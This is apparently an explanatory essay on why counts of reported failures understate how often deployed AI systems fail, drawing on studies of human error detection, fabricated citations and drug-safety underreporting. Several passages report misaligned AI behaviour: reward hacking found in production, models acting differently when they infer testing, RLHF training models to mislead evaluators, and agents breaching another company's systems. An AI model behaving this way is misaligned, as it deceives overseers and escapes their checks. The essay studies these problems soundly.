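# Unnoticed and unreported failures: the limits of field evidence about deployed AI

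## How a failure becomes a counted failure

Operational evidence is data from a system's real use, used to support a claim about its safety. For an AI system it can be a file of user complaints, a public list of incidents, a sample of logged conversations, or just the fact that a product has run for months without a known disaster. Engineers in older fields, such as railway signalling, have long argued from the same kind of record, usually under the name "proven in use". But a failure normally enters such a record only after somebody has noticed it, recognised it as a failure and reported it. A short list of failures may therefore mean that the system seldom fails, or that people seldom notice, recognise or report its failures.

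### Why safety arguments draw on real use

Developers and regulators have begun to use safety cases to argue that AI systems are safe. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety case as a documented, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. The claim might be that a model cannot perform some harmful task, and the evidence might be test results; the argument explains why those results bear on the claim. Operational data is one of the seven families of evidence the paper lists.

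Assessors of the strongest models already rely on field evidence. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe through the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already spent weeks in public use without a major incident. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely it is that a major incident would have become known within those weeks.

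Tests before release miss problems that only real use can reveal. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, points out that such tests mostly take place in controlled environments, which cannot reproduce the variety of real interactions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the result an "evaluation gap". For example, it cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark scores gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real interactions.

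In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI give three reasons for the gap between testing and deployment. Test suites cover too few kinds of use, testers choose difficult prompts rather than typical ones, and models sometimes infer that they are being tested and behave differently. To address this, they took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off at a user's message, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. But for one misbehaviour of GPT-5.4, a form of reward hacking (gaming the training signal), the forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the rate in production was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the simulated environment and the live one. They discovered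 the error only because they ran an automatic grader over live traffic, and might never have learned of it from complaints alone.

### Failures, uses and two different rates

For the purpose of a safety claim, a failure is a use in which the system does what the claim rules out. People who keep records disagree about which events to count. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) shows that the OECD's definition of an AI incident covers only events that led to harm, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection, also includes near harm. If a chatbot recommends a lethal dose and a nurse spots the mistake in time, the event belongs in the database but does not meet the OECD's definition.

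A use is one occasion on which the system could fail. In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) distinguish software that acts on demand from software that runs continuously. The natural unit of use is the demand for the first and the hour for the second. For a chatbot, the unit could be a reply, a conversation or a whole task, and the choice changes the failure rate. If 100 conversations contain 20 replies each, and ten of the conversations contain one bad reply each, the system fails in 10% of conversations and 0.5% of replies.

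The failure rate, p, is the true share of uses in which the system fails, whether or not anyone notices. The reported rate is the number of reported failures divided by the number of uses. Drug regulators keep the two separate. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, under regulatory guidance companies should not state how frequent a side effect is using report rates from a spontaneous reporting system, which relies on people to send reports in. For a side effect that surfaces only after a drug is on sale, they should base the frequency on the number of patients they studied.

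### From failure to count

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe the path into a public incident database as a funnel with six filters:

1. Detection: the harm occurs in a form that somebody can detect.
2. Attribution: somebody recognises it as a failure of an AI system.
3. Recording: somebody makes a record, and the record survives.
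4. Disclosure: the record reaches a person who reports it.
5. Capture: the database picks up the report.
6. Scope: the report fits the database's definition of an incident.

Detection and attribution together make up the detection probability, d, which is the chance that someone notices a failure and recognises it as one. This probability can be low even when nobody behaves badly. Mengesha and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes. No applicant has the means to pursue the pattern, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the system without anyone having identified the fault. Automatic monitoring helps, but only to a point. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in generative-AI cloud services in which people rather than automatic monitors reported 38.3% of the total, which excludes any incidents that both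 missed.

The other four filters make up the reporting probability, r, which is the chance that a noticed failure reaches the record in question. A user who spots a wrong answer and closes the window may leave no record of it. A company may keep a careful log but not share it. Even a famous incident can be excluded at the last filter. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* discusses the 2026 breach by OpenAI's agents of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California officials said that the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, so a complete count of mandatory reports there could still omit it.

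Outsiders often struggle to tell which filter stopped a failure. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, recount that in the summer of 2026 a security evaluation at OpenAI lacked the safeguards to stop its models from compromising another AI company's systems. Developers then quickly identified similar incidents at other firms, which nobody had previously "discovered or disclosed". That phrase leaves open whether the incidents were lost in d, because nobody had found them, or in r, because a firm had found them but not disclosed them. Better searching would fix the first kind of loss, but a firm that already knows about an incident won't add it to the public count by searching more.

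The chance that a failure ends up in the count is the ascertainment probability, a:

a = d × r

The formula holds even if noticing and reporting are not independent, because r applies only to failures that someone has noticed. If there are no false reports, the expected reported rate is a × p.

If people use a system a million times and it fails 1,000 times, p is 0.1%. If users notice 200 of those failures (20%) and report 20 of the 200 (10%), then d is 0.2, r is 0.1 and a is 0.02. The reported rate is 20 per million, but the true rate is 1,000 per million. Nobody can work out the true rate from the 20 reports alone, because a system that failed 20 times and had every failure reported would produce the same record, as would one that failed 100 times and had a fifth of its failures reported. Separating a from p requires information from outside the reports, such as an audit sample, in which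 someone checks randomly drawn uses whether or not anyone complained.

Small losses at each stage compound. If each of the six filters let through 80% of the failures that reached it, only 26% of all failures would be counted.

Because a is also an average, it can hide large differences between kinds of failure. Mengesha and colleagues expect sudden, dramatic harm to vocal English-speaking victims to be the most likely to reach the record, and slow, diffuse harm to people in remote or marginalised groups to be the least likely. Suppose that ten of the 1,000 failures were dramatic and that all ten reached the record, together with about 1% of the remaining 990. The count is still 20, but dramatic failures make up half of the record and only 1% of all failures. An engineer who set priorities from the record would devote half the effort to them.

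### Other faults in field data

Missing failures are easy to confuse with other defects, which call for other repairs.

One is a shortage of data. Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, use the Therac-25 as an example. This radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. From rough assumptions about the number of machines and patients, they estimate that it delivered 100,000 treatments, half of them before the first overdose. A reviewer on the day before that overdose would have seen about 50,000 treatments without a failure. Schäbe and Braband count these as 50,000 operating hours, far short of the 300,000 that the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 requires for even its lowest level. They also assume a working complaint system. Without one, the record might have been incomplete as well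 as too short.

Sometimes nobody knows how often a system was used, and a count of failures alone can then suggest the wrong trend. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how often chatbots in the United States encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in users who sought support. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of such conversations rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The number of conversations in which users sought this support rose faster, from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went wrong fell from 60% to about a third. Both counts are extrapolated from figures that OpenAI published about its own product, and the true values could be quite different.

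False reports and duplicates inflate the count. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* (Loke, Price and Herxheimer, 2007) warns that some cases in any spontaneous reporting system are inevitably spurious. When Mengesha and colleagues searched a news-based incident monitor for cases of chatbots and self-harm in 2025, they found 77 matching entries. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, three individual cases remained.

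Late reports, finally, are missing only for a while. News articles about an AI incident may appear months or even years after the event. If half of the 20 reports in the example took more than a year to arrive, the count after one year would be 10, and patience would bring in the rest. (Delay does more damage to tests that run while the reports are still coming in.)

More use makes the estimate of the reported failure rate more precise, but it does not correct for failures that go unreported. Suppose people use the example system ten million times instead of one million, with the same habits of noticing and reporting. There are now 10,000 failures and 200 reports. The reported rate is still 20 per million, and the 95% confidence interval around it has narrowed from roughly 12–31 per million to 17–23, but the true rate is still 1,000 per million.

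### No failures in n uses

The strongest-looking operational record is one with no failures at all. The usual way to read it is the zero-failure bound: the highest failure rate still compatible, at a stated confidence, with having seen none. If each use fails independently with probability p, the chance of n uses without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Set that chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

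p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

So 3,000 uses without a failure support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the system fails in fewer than one use in 1,000. A system with a higher failure rate would have failed at least once in more than 95% of such runs. The same claim at 99% confidence requires about 4,600 uses without a failure. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule of 3/n to surgeons who claimed zero mortality in a series of more than 30 operations. For the Therac-25 just before its first overdose, the rule gives an upper bound of 6 overdoses per 100,000 treatments. On Schäbe and Braband's estimates, the eventual tally was six overdoses in 100,000 treatments, so the clean record had not ruled out the rate that followed.

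The derivation assumes that future uses will resemble past ones. Engineers rightly debate this, since control software that had worked on the Ariane 4 rocket brought down the first Ariane 5, which flew a different path. The derivation also assumes that every failure is counted, which is easier to miss. The expression (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that no failure happens, but the observer knows only that none was counted. The two are the same only if a equals 1. Ladkin and Littlewood therefore require that failure detection be "known to be perfect", with no false positives, and Schäbe and Braband require that every failure be observable and recorded. In the example with a at 0.02, 3,000 uses would include at least one failure 95% of the time, yet the count would stay at zero about 94% of the time. Correcting the bound requires a value for a.

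The same reasoning applies to surveys. The article *Missing data as data* compares a city where 99% of people answer and report no burglaries with one where only 10% answer and report none. The lack of reported burglaries in the first city is much stronger evidence that burglaries are rare there.

For some systems, testers can detect every failure. *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) describes how engineers tested the computer-based protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station with 5,000 simulated emergencies, to support a claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000 demands at 99% confidence. The bound requires a perfect "oracle", a way to tell whether each response was a failure. This is fairly easy to supply for a reactor, because every simulated emergency ought to end in a shutdown, but no comparable signal shows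 whether a chatbot has answered a legal question correctly.

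## Errors in language-model output that nobody notices

A silent failure gives the user no sign that anything went wrong. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in the infrastructure that runs language models, separates silent failures from loud ones, such as crashes, timeouts and error codes, which set off alarms and leave traces that engineers can follow. In a silent failure, the server returns its usual success code and passes every health check, and only the content of the reply is wrong. The detection probability, d, is therefore close to 1 for a crash and can be close to 0 for a wrong answer. *FailureAtlas*, which itself lists only two silent failures, argues that they seldom appear in issue trackers because few deployments have any means of detecting them.

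A language model can hide a failure that would otherwise be obvious. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents eight weeks of incidents in a personal assistant that Wu built and runs on several language models. In one incident, a logging bug saved an error page where the assistant expected source material. The model that read the page wrote an industry analysis about a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had never happened, and the assistant delivered it as a routine digest. Every automatic test passed. A simpler program would probably have shown the error page, and its user would have known at once that something was broken.

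### Why a wrong answer passes for a right one

Errors go unnoticed partly because a model writes false sentences with the same grammar, tone and formatting as true ones. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) argues that readers who rely on mental shortcuts accept the false sentences for that reason. Omissions are even harder to spot, because nothing on the page is wrong. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers and ran AI reviewers on them. The seven errors that no system caught were all deletions.

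Users also tend to ask about things they do not know, so they may not recognize a wrong answer. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes how Air Canada's chatbot told a grieving passenger that he could apply for a bereavement fare retroactively. The airline did not allow this, but the passenger had asked because he did not know the policy.

Checking a model's output often means doing the work the user hoped to avoid. To check a summary properly, someone has to read the original, and to check a legal brief, they have to look up every case.

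An error may go unnoticed because the harm comes later and falls on someone other than the model's user. If a doctor sends a patient wrong advice that a model drafted, the patient may get worse weeks later without either of them connecting this to the draft.

### How many errors people catch

To measure d directly, researchers can give people output with known errors and count how many they catch. Biro and colleagues did this in a 2025 simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine*. According to the PcMED Project's summary of the study, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, 20 primary-care doctors reviewed 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies and edited the replies before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained errors. At least 13 doctors missed each of the four, and on average a doctor missed about two thirds of them. Only one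 doctor dealt with all four. The sample was small and came from a single hospital system, but d was only about a third even though the reviewers were professionals working in their own field. The next person with a chance to notice an error would be the patient, who usually knows less than the doctor.

An older experiment suggests that training can lower d without changing the failure rate. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method that trains a model to produce outputs people approve of. In the study, 35 people judged answers to questions about long texts, with three minutes for each answer, and ten computing students judged programs, with ten minutes for each. They saw outputs from before and after the training without knowing which was which. The training made them approve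 more outputs, but hardly more of the outputs were correct. The share of wrong outputs they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one version of the question-answering experiment, from 46.7% to 70.2% in another, and from 29.6% to 47.9% for programs.

Before the training, a wrong program typically failed the first test that an evaluator wrote. Afterwards, wrong programs could pass all of an evaluator's tests, and they were harder to read. In the programming experiment, the share of errors that evaluators noticed, d, fell from about 70% to 52%. A log of those noticed errors would therefore have shrunk by about a quarter with no real improvement in the model. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the model's wrong outputs misled people far less often.

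Those models were small by today's standards. Later experiments have not repeated the before-and-after comparison, but people in them still missed many errors even when checking was their only task. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested 86 programmers on assertions, lines of code that state what a function's result must satisfy. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the assertions, and half of those in the experiment were wrong. Each programmer judged ten. They identified 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. Plain-English explanations did not help overall. Poor explanations made people more confident than no explanation did, and less accurate than good ones did.

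In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied conditions closer to ordinary work. They had 36 programmers each complete six short tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it contained a defect that made the supplied checks fail, and in two it contained a defect that the checks did not expose. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. Of the 71 defects that the checks did not expose and for which there were usable results, participants fixed 28 (39%).

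The logs help explain the other 43 cases. In 65 of the 71 cases the programmer did more checking than required, so laziness explains little. But in many cases they only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. A programmer could expose the defect by entering a charge and an equal refund, but not by testing cancelled charges, which the code handled correctly. In 35 cases the programmers' tests produced evidence of the defect, but in five of those they looked at the evidence and misunderstood it. In four more cases they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. If those four count as detections, d was about 45%.

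Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The fix rate also depended on the defect, ranging from 8% in the hardest task to 75% in the easiest. So d has no single value for errors by language models, and an experimenter who plants subtler errors will get a lower value.

### How long silent failures last

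Outside the laboratory, nobody knows in advance where the errors are, so researchers have to work from failures that came to light. Bajaj sorted 36 publicly documented incidents by cause and by how people discovered them. Nineteen (53%) were silent, meaning that no monitoring alert fired and an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint revealed the failure.

| Kind of failure | Incidents | Silent | Median time to detection |
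|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure: the servers fail to deliver replies | 4 | 0 | 2 hours |
| Integration: faults in the prompts, search or tools around the model | 10 | 4 | 48 hours |
| Safety and compliance: output breaks a law or policy, or invents legal citations | 13 | 8 | 72 hours |
| Model drift: the model's behaviour changes without the operator's knowledge | 4 | 2 | 120 hours |
| Evaluation: the tests or monitors are themselves faulty | 5 | 5 | 720 hours |

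The ordering is believable, since a dead server is easier to notice than a faulty test, but the exact figures are less trustworthy. Bajaj assigned the labels alone, and an independent check covered only the causes of 20 incidents. Evaluation failures are silent by definition, and excluding them lowers the share of silent incidents to 14 of 31, or 45%. One of the incidents is the British Post Office's Horizon scandal, which involved accounting software, not a language model. The paper also describes silent failures as ones that surface after weeks or months, which is hard to reconcile with a median of three days for a class in which 8 of 13 incidents were silent. User complaints count as a way of discovering a silent failure, so users noticed some of these errors.

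A bigger problem is that the set contains only incidents that somebody eventually discovered, so it understates the share of failures that are silent. Suppose that a system fails 1,000 times, 200 times loudly and 800 times silently, and that people discover all of the loud failures and a quarter of the silent ones. The record will contain 200 of each, and a reader would conclude that half of all failures are silent, when the true share is 80%. The error grows as silent failures become harder to discover. If people discovered only one in eight, silent failures would make up a third of the record.

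The same bias affects times to detection. Wu's 22 incidents, all silent, went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. But the assistant had been running only since early March 2026, and the record closed on 2 June, so the record could not include a failure that takes six months to surface. Wu acknowledges that the study necessarily omits failures that are still silent.

### Fabricated citations

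An invented reference should be one of the easier errors to catch, because anyone can look it up to check whether it exists. Yet in 2023 a New York attorney filed a brief in *Mata v. Avianca* that cited six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The case names looked real, and the attorney did not notice on review that they were fake.

Experts in AI miss such references too. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, analysed 100 fabricated citations in 53 papers that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted in 2025. Three to five expert reviewers had read each paper. The company GPTZero found the citations later, by scanning 4,841 accepted papers with an automatic tool and checking the flagged references by hand. Two thirds were complete inventions. Some were barely disguised: one named its authors as "John Smith and Jane Doe", another as "Firstname Lastname". Others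 carried a valid identifier that led to a different paper, so that a reviewer who clicked on the link would have found something real. (An entry in Bajaj's reference list has a similar defect: its authors and title do not match the paper at the identifier.)

Ansari concludes that peer review does not include effective checks of citations. The sample shows that reviewers miss fabrications, but not how often, because it excludes every paper whose reviewers spotted an invented reference and either had it removed or rejected the paper. An unnoticed fabrication may also spread. Ansari found one of the 100 fabricated references in an early version of another paper, where it was later corrected, and suggests that a model had learned the false reference from that version.

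Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined every paper from three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025 and found nearly 300 that cited at least one work that does not exist. Half of these papers came from the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) checked research on computing education and confirmed that 30 of 464 suspicious references were fabricated, spread across 14 papers. At one conference, the number of fabricated references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

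These searches covered defined sets of papers, so their results can serve as minimum rates. At NeurIPS, at least 53 of 4,841 papers, or 1.1%, contained a fabricated citation, if GPTZero's manual checks were right. The true share could be higher, and *Testing Our Foundations* calls its own count a conservative lower bound because it used restrictive criteria. None of the counts includes real papers cited for claims they do not contain, an error that a tool would miss if it checked only whether the cited work exists.

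A list of court filings that cite cases invented by a language model can't show how common such filings are. Nobody knows how many filings a model helped to write, or how likely an invented case is to be caught. Courts learn of one when a judge or an opposing lawyer looks it up. In a contested lawsuit the other side has good reason to do that, but an internal memo or a brief in an undefended case may have no second reader. If 100 such filings are known, the total could be 110 or 10,000. If the list grows, lawyers may be citing more invented cases, or judges may have started to check.

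### What complaints and thumbs-down buttons detect

Many chatbots let users rate a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. These ratings record whether users liked the reply, which depends on what they noticed. In Biro and colleagues' simulation, the doctors missed two thirds of the errors in the AI drafts, yet 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 70% that they were accurate. A hospital that relied on the doctors' ratings would have received a favourable report.

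Asking users how sure they are does not reliably reveal the errors they missed. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, programmers rated their confidence from 1 to 5 after each task. In the first round, the average was 4.30 when they had fixed the silent defect and 4.12 when they had not. Of the 43 failures, programmers rated their confidence 4 or 5 in 34.

Feedback also contains false alarms, which can outnumber valid complaints when errors are rare. Kaufman and Murali's programmers rejected 49% of the incorrect assertions, but also 26% of the correct ones. If they judged 10,000 assertions of which 1% were wrong, they would reject 49 of the 100 wrong ones and about 2,570 of the 9,900 correct ones, so fewer than 2% of their rejections would point to a real error. Real users give feedback far less readily than participants who must answer every time, and their complaints may be better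 founded. Still, a developer can easily receive complaints that are mostly mistaken and miss half of the errors. If the developer trains the next model on those ratings, Wen and colleagues' results suggest that its remaining errors will be harder to notice.

Complaints are much better at revealing errors when users have something to compare the answer with. A person reading the output of Wu's assistant found about 70% of its silent failures, while more than 4,000 automatic tests found almost none. But that reader had designed the system and knew what it was supposed to produce. Developers who send a model similar requests every day can compare its answers with earlier ones, and in March 2023 some of them noticed that GPT-4 was behaving differently. Bajaj estimates that their forum posts revealed the change about a week after it began, and no monitoring alert had fired. A customer who loses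 money because of a wrong answer also has a strong reason to complain. Someone who reads a plausible summary once and never sees the original has nothing to compare it with and no reason to complain.

### Learning and vigilance

Experienced users may do better than these results suggest. People who work with language models every day could learn where the errors tend to be, and there is some evidence of learning. Dissanayake and colleagues ran their tasks in two rounds and showed participants their results in between. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They aimed their checks better and interpreted the results better, but did not check more often.

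The participants improved after someone who had already found the defects told them how their solutions had done. Ordinary users seldom get that feedback, and they may conclude from a run of apparent successes that checking is unnecessary. In the same experiment, people with more experience of AI agents were no better at fixing silent defects. Knowledge of the subject did help. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%, although the advanced and beginner groups each had only six or seven people.

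Even specialists can follow a wrong suggestion on a task that they usually get right. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten ratings were all correct, which established trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the rating was wrong, very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%, and inexperienced radiologists' from 80% to 20%. The system was simulated and was not a language model, so these figures are weak evidence of the size of the effect with chatbots.

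Vigilance may also fade quickly. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects in the task right after a visible agent failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and the researchers call the result suggestive. It fits the prevalence effect, a well-known pattern in visual search in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports an image-labelling study in which people missed more than half of the targets when only 10% of the images contained one.

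Adding reviewers does not necessarily help when each one misses most errors. If seven people each independently miss 60% of the errors, a majority vote misses 71%. Following up on any single reviewer's objection would miss far fewer but raise more false alarms.

Telling people that AI was involved may not make them check more carefully either. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, 2026) asked 447 Microsoft engineers to review four pieces of code, three of which had planted bugs. The researchers randomly varied whether a label said the author had used AI. The label had no detectable effect on the engineers' ratings of the code or on how many comments they wrote. Some participants may have overlooked the label, and the researchers did not measure how many bugs the participants found.

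Human reviewers are writing fewer comments on code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracked public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. By June 2026, reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had written on code in early 2024, and 46% as many on other changes. This does not prove that reviewers are missing more bugs, because better code needs fewer comments. But with fewer comments, there are fewer places where an otherwise unnoticed error could be recorded.

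The experiments probably overstate detection in one respect. Their participants met errors in 4 of 18 messages, half of the assertions, and two thirds of the coding tasks if the visible defects are included. Errors are rarer in everyday use of a good model, and if the prevalence effect carries over from images to text, d will be lower. Higher stakes could raise d. One of the programmers said that the tasks felt unimportant and that they would have checked a serious one more.

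If users check answers less carefully as models improve, counts of noticed errors will exaggerate the improvement. For example, if a new model reduces the error rate from 10% of answers to 1%, and users who have grown used to good answers notice 30% of the errors instead of 60%, noticed errors fall from 6% of answers to 0.3%. That is a twentyfold drop, while the true error rate has fallen only tenfold.

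## Failures that are noticed but not reported: the evidence from medicine

People who notice a failure may not report it. Medical researchers have studied this underreporting for decades because drug regulators depend on people's reports. Clinical trials are too small and too short to reveal every side effect, so regulators collect spontaneous reports of suspected reactions after a drug reaches the market.

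In the United States the reports go to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Drug companies must submit them by law, but reporting by doctors is mostly voluntary, according to the FDA's 2024 best-practice guide for its staff. Until 2026 the agency handled about six million reports a year in seven databases, which covered products from vaccines to animal food, according to its announcement of the single system that replaced them.

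### Measuring what the reports leave out

To find out how many cases are missing, researchers need a second count, made by actively searching for cases. They might follow every patient on a ward or read the records of everyone who took a certain drug, then check how many of the reactions they found had also reached the reporting system.

Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, collected 37 such studies from 12 countries. In the median study, 94% of the reactions never reached the reporting system, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. In general practice, the median share unreported was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. In hospitals, it was 95% even for serious reactions. In the 19 studies that each looked for a specific serious reaction to a specific drug, the median share unreported was 85%.

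These figures measure the ascertainment probability, a, which was about 6% in the median study, and not the reporting probability, r, because Hazell and Shakir counted every reaction that the intensive search found and the reporting system lacked. The 94% missing from the system therefore includes both reactions that doctors failed to recognise, such as a drug rash mistaken for an infection, and reactions that they recognised but didn't report. If doctors recognised half of the reactions, an a of 6% means that they reported 12% of those they recognised. If they recognised a fifth, they reported 30%.

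The result also depends on how hard the researchers looked. A more thorough search finds more mild reactions, which doctors are less likely to report, so under-reporting looks worse. Reactions that the search missed are in neither count.

The share of drug reactions that get reported varies widely even within one database. *Empirical estimation of under-reporting* (2017) compared the number of reports to the FDA with the number of reactions predicted from drug labels and published research. For statins, which lower cholesterol, the estimated share reported ranged from roughly 0.01% to 44%, depending on the drug and the reaction. For some biological drugs it exceeded 100%. The true share can't exceed 100%, so either the predictions were too low or some of the reports were duplicates or false alarms. FDA training slides mention published estimates that 1–10% of reactions get reported, but add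 that the true figure is unknown and that the agency does not assume one.

### Why people stay silent

In 1976 the British physician William Inman proposed a list of reasons why doctors fail to report, which became known as the "seven deadly sins". Later researchers extended it. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, sorted the findings of 65 studies under these headings. The most common were:

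| Reason | What health professionals said or believed | Share of the 65 studies | Average share of respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | They could not recognise a reaction, did not know how to report it, or thought that only serious ones counted | 86% | 38% |
| Lethargy | They had no time, put it off or forgot | 85% | 33% |
| Complacency | Serious reactions are already known by the time a drug goes on sale | 46% | 29% |
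| Diffidence | They would look foolish if they reported a mere suspicion | 45% | 27% |
| Insecurity | It is almost impossible to tell whether the drug was to blame | 34% | 34% |
| No form | They had no reporting form when they needed one | 34% | 37% |
| Legal worries | A report might involve them in a lawsuit | 29% | 20% |
| Indifference | One case would add nothing to medical knowledge | 28% | 24% |

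The review's headline percentages, in the third column, are easy to misread as shares of the people surveyed. Ignorance came up in 86% of the studies, but on average only 38% of respondents gave it as a reason for not reporting. Ignorance is also partly a failure of detection, because the category includes doctors who did not recognise the reaction.

Complacency about drug safety can sustain itself. Doctors who believe that a drug on the market must be safe send in fewer reports, and the lack of reports then seems to confirm their belief.

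Response rates in the surveys were as low as 16%, and none of the 65 studies described the people who did not respond. Someone who is too busy to report a reaction may also be too busy to fill in a questionnaire, so the surveys could easily understate lethargy as a reason for not reporting.

Training can raise the number of reports, at least for a time. *Improving adverse drug event reporting by healthcare professionals* (Shalviri, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2024) is a Cochrane systematic review of 15 studies. An education session combined with a reminder card and a reporting form roughly tripled the number of reports (confidence interval 1.5 to 5.9 times). In a single study, adding questions about drug reactions to the form that staff complete at discharge doubled the number of reports. Shalviri and colleagues rate the certainty of both results as low. The evidence on letters, financial incentives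 and links in electronic patient records was too weak to show whether they work. García-Abeijon and colleagues add that the effect of training fades, so hospitals would have to repeat it.

If only 6% of reactions are counted, tripling that share still leaves 82% uncounted. Reports about new drugs rose even more, almost ninefold in the two studies that measured them, so new drugs would have seemed to become more dangerous relative to old ones after the training. Some of the extra reports may also have been mistaken, and none of the 15 studies counted false reports.

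### Hospital records and incident reports

Hospitals also ask their staff to report harm to patients, and the Inspector General's office at the US health department (HHS OIG) has twice checked how much of that harm the hospitals record. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) used a random sample of 780 patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people, who had left hospital in October 2008. Nurses and coders screened the patients' records for signs of possible harm. Doctors then reviewed 420 cases in full and identified 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient.

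The office then asked the hospitals whether their incident reporting systems contained these events. Every hospital that replied had such a system, but the systems had captured only 40 (14%) of the 293 events covered by the replies. Staff had reported only two of the 18 most serious events, which ended in death or permanent disability. The true share may be a little higher than 14%, because the office asked two years after the events and some hospitals may have lost or withheld reports.

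Hospital administrators, not the staff involved, supplied the reasons. They thought staff had probably not considered 62% of all the events reportable, for instance because nobody had made a visible mistake, or because the harm was a known side effect or happened all the time. Another 25% were of a kind that staff usually did report, and the administrators suspected that staff had lacked time or assumed a colleague would report them. Habit seems to matter a good deal, since staff reported every patient fall in the sample but only one of 17 catheter-related events.

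These answers allow a rough split between noticing and reporting. If the administrators were right, staff recognised about 38% of the events as reportable and reported a little over a third of those:

a = d × r ≈ 0.38 × 0.36 ≈ 0.14

On that reading, the two losses were about equally large. But a nurse may well have recognised an expected side effect as harm and decided that it did not need a report, in which case d was higher and r lower. Part of the gap also comes from different definitions, because the office counted harm caused by care and many staff reported only errors. That difference explains less well why nobody reported 16 deaths and permanent disabilities.

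The office repeated the exercise with patients discharged in October 2018. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025) found that hospitals had missed 49% of the events. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, the office could not tell whether hospitals had captured another 16%, which leaves about 35% that they had definitely captured. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 14%, because the later study included events captured by any surveillance system. Fierce Healthcare notes that reviews of medical records had flagged 54% of the captured events and real-time monitoring 40%. The increase may therefore reflect more searching by hospitals, with staff reporting no more often than before.

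A companion memo from the same office, *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), isolates r by examining the 94 events that hospitals had already captured in their own systems. Federal programmes or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of these to an outside body, and the hospitals reported five. Of the seven events that hospitals failed to report to states, two had contributed to a patient's death and two had caused permanent harm. Staff had sometimes misjudged whether the rules applied. Fifteen events is a small sample, though, and the office counted "don't know" as "not reported".

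### Stimulated reporting

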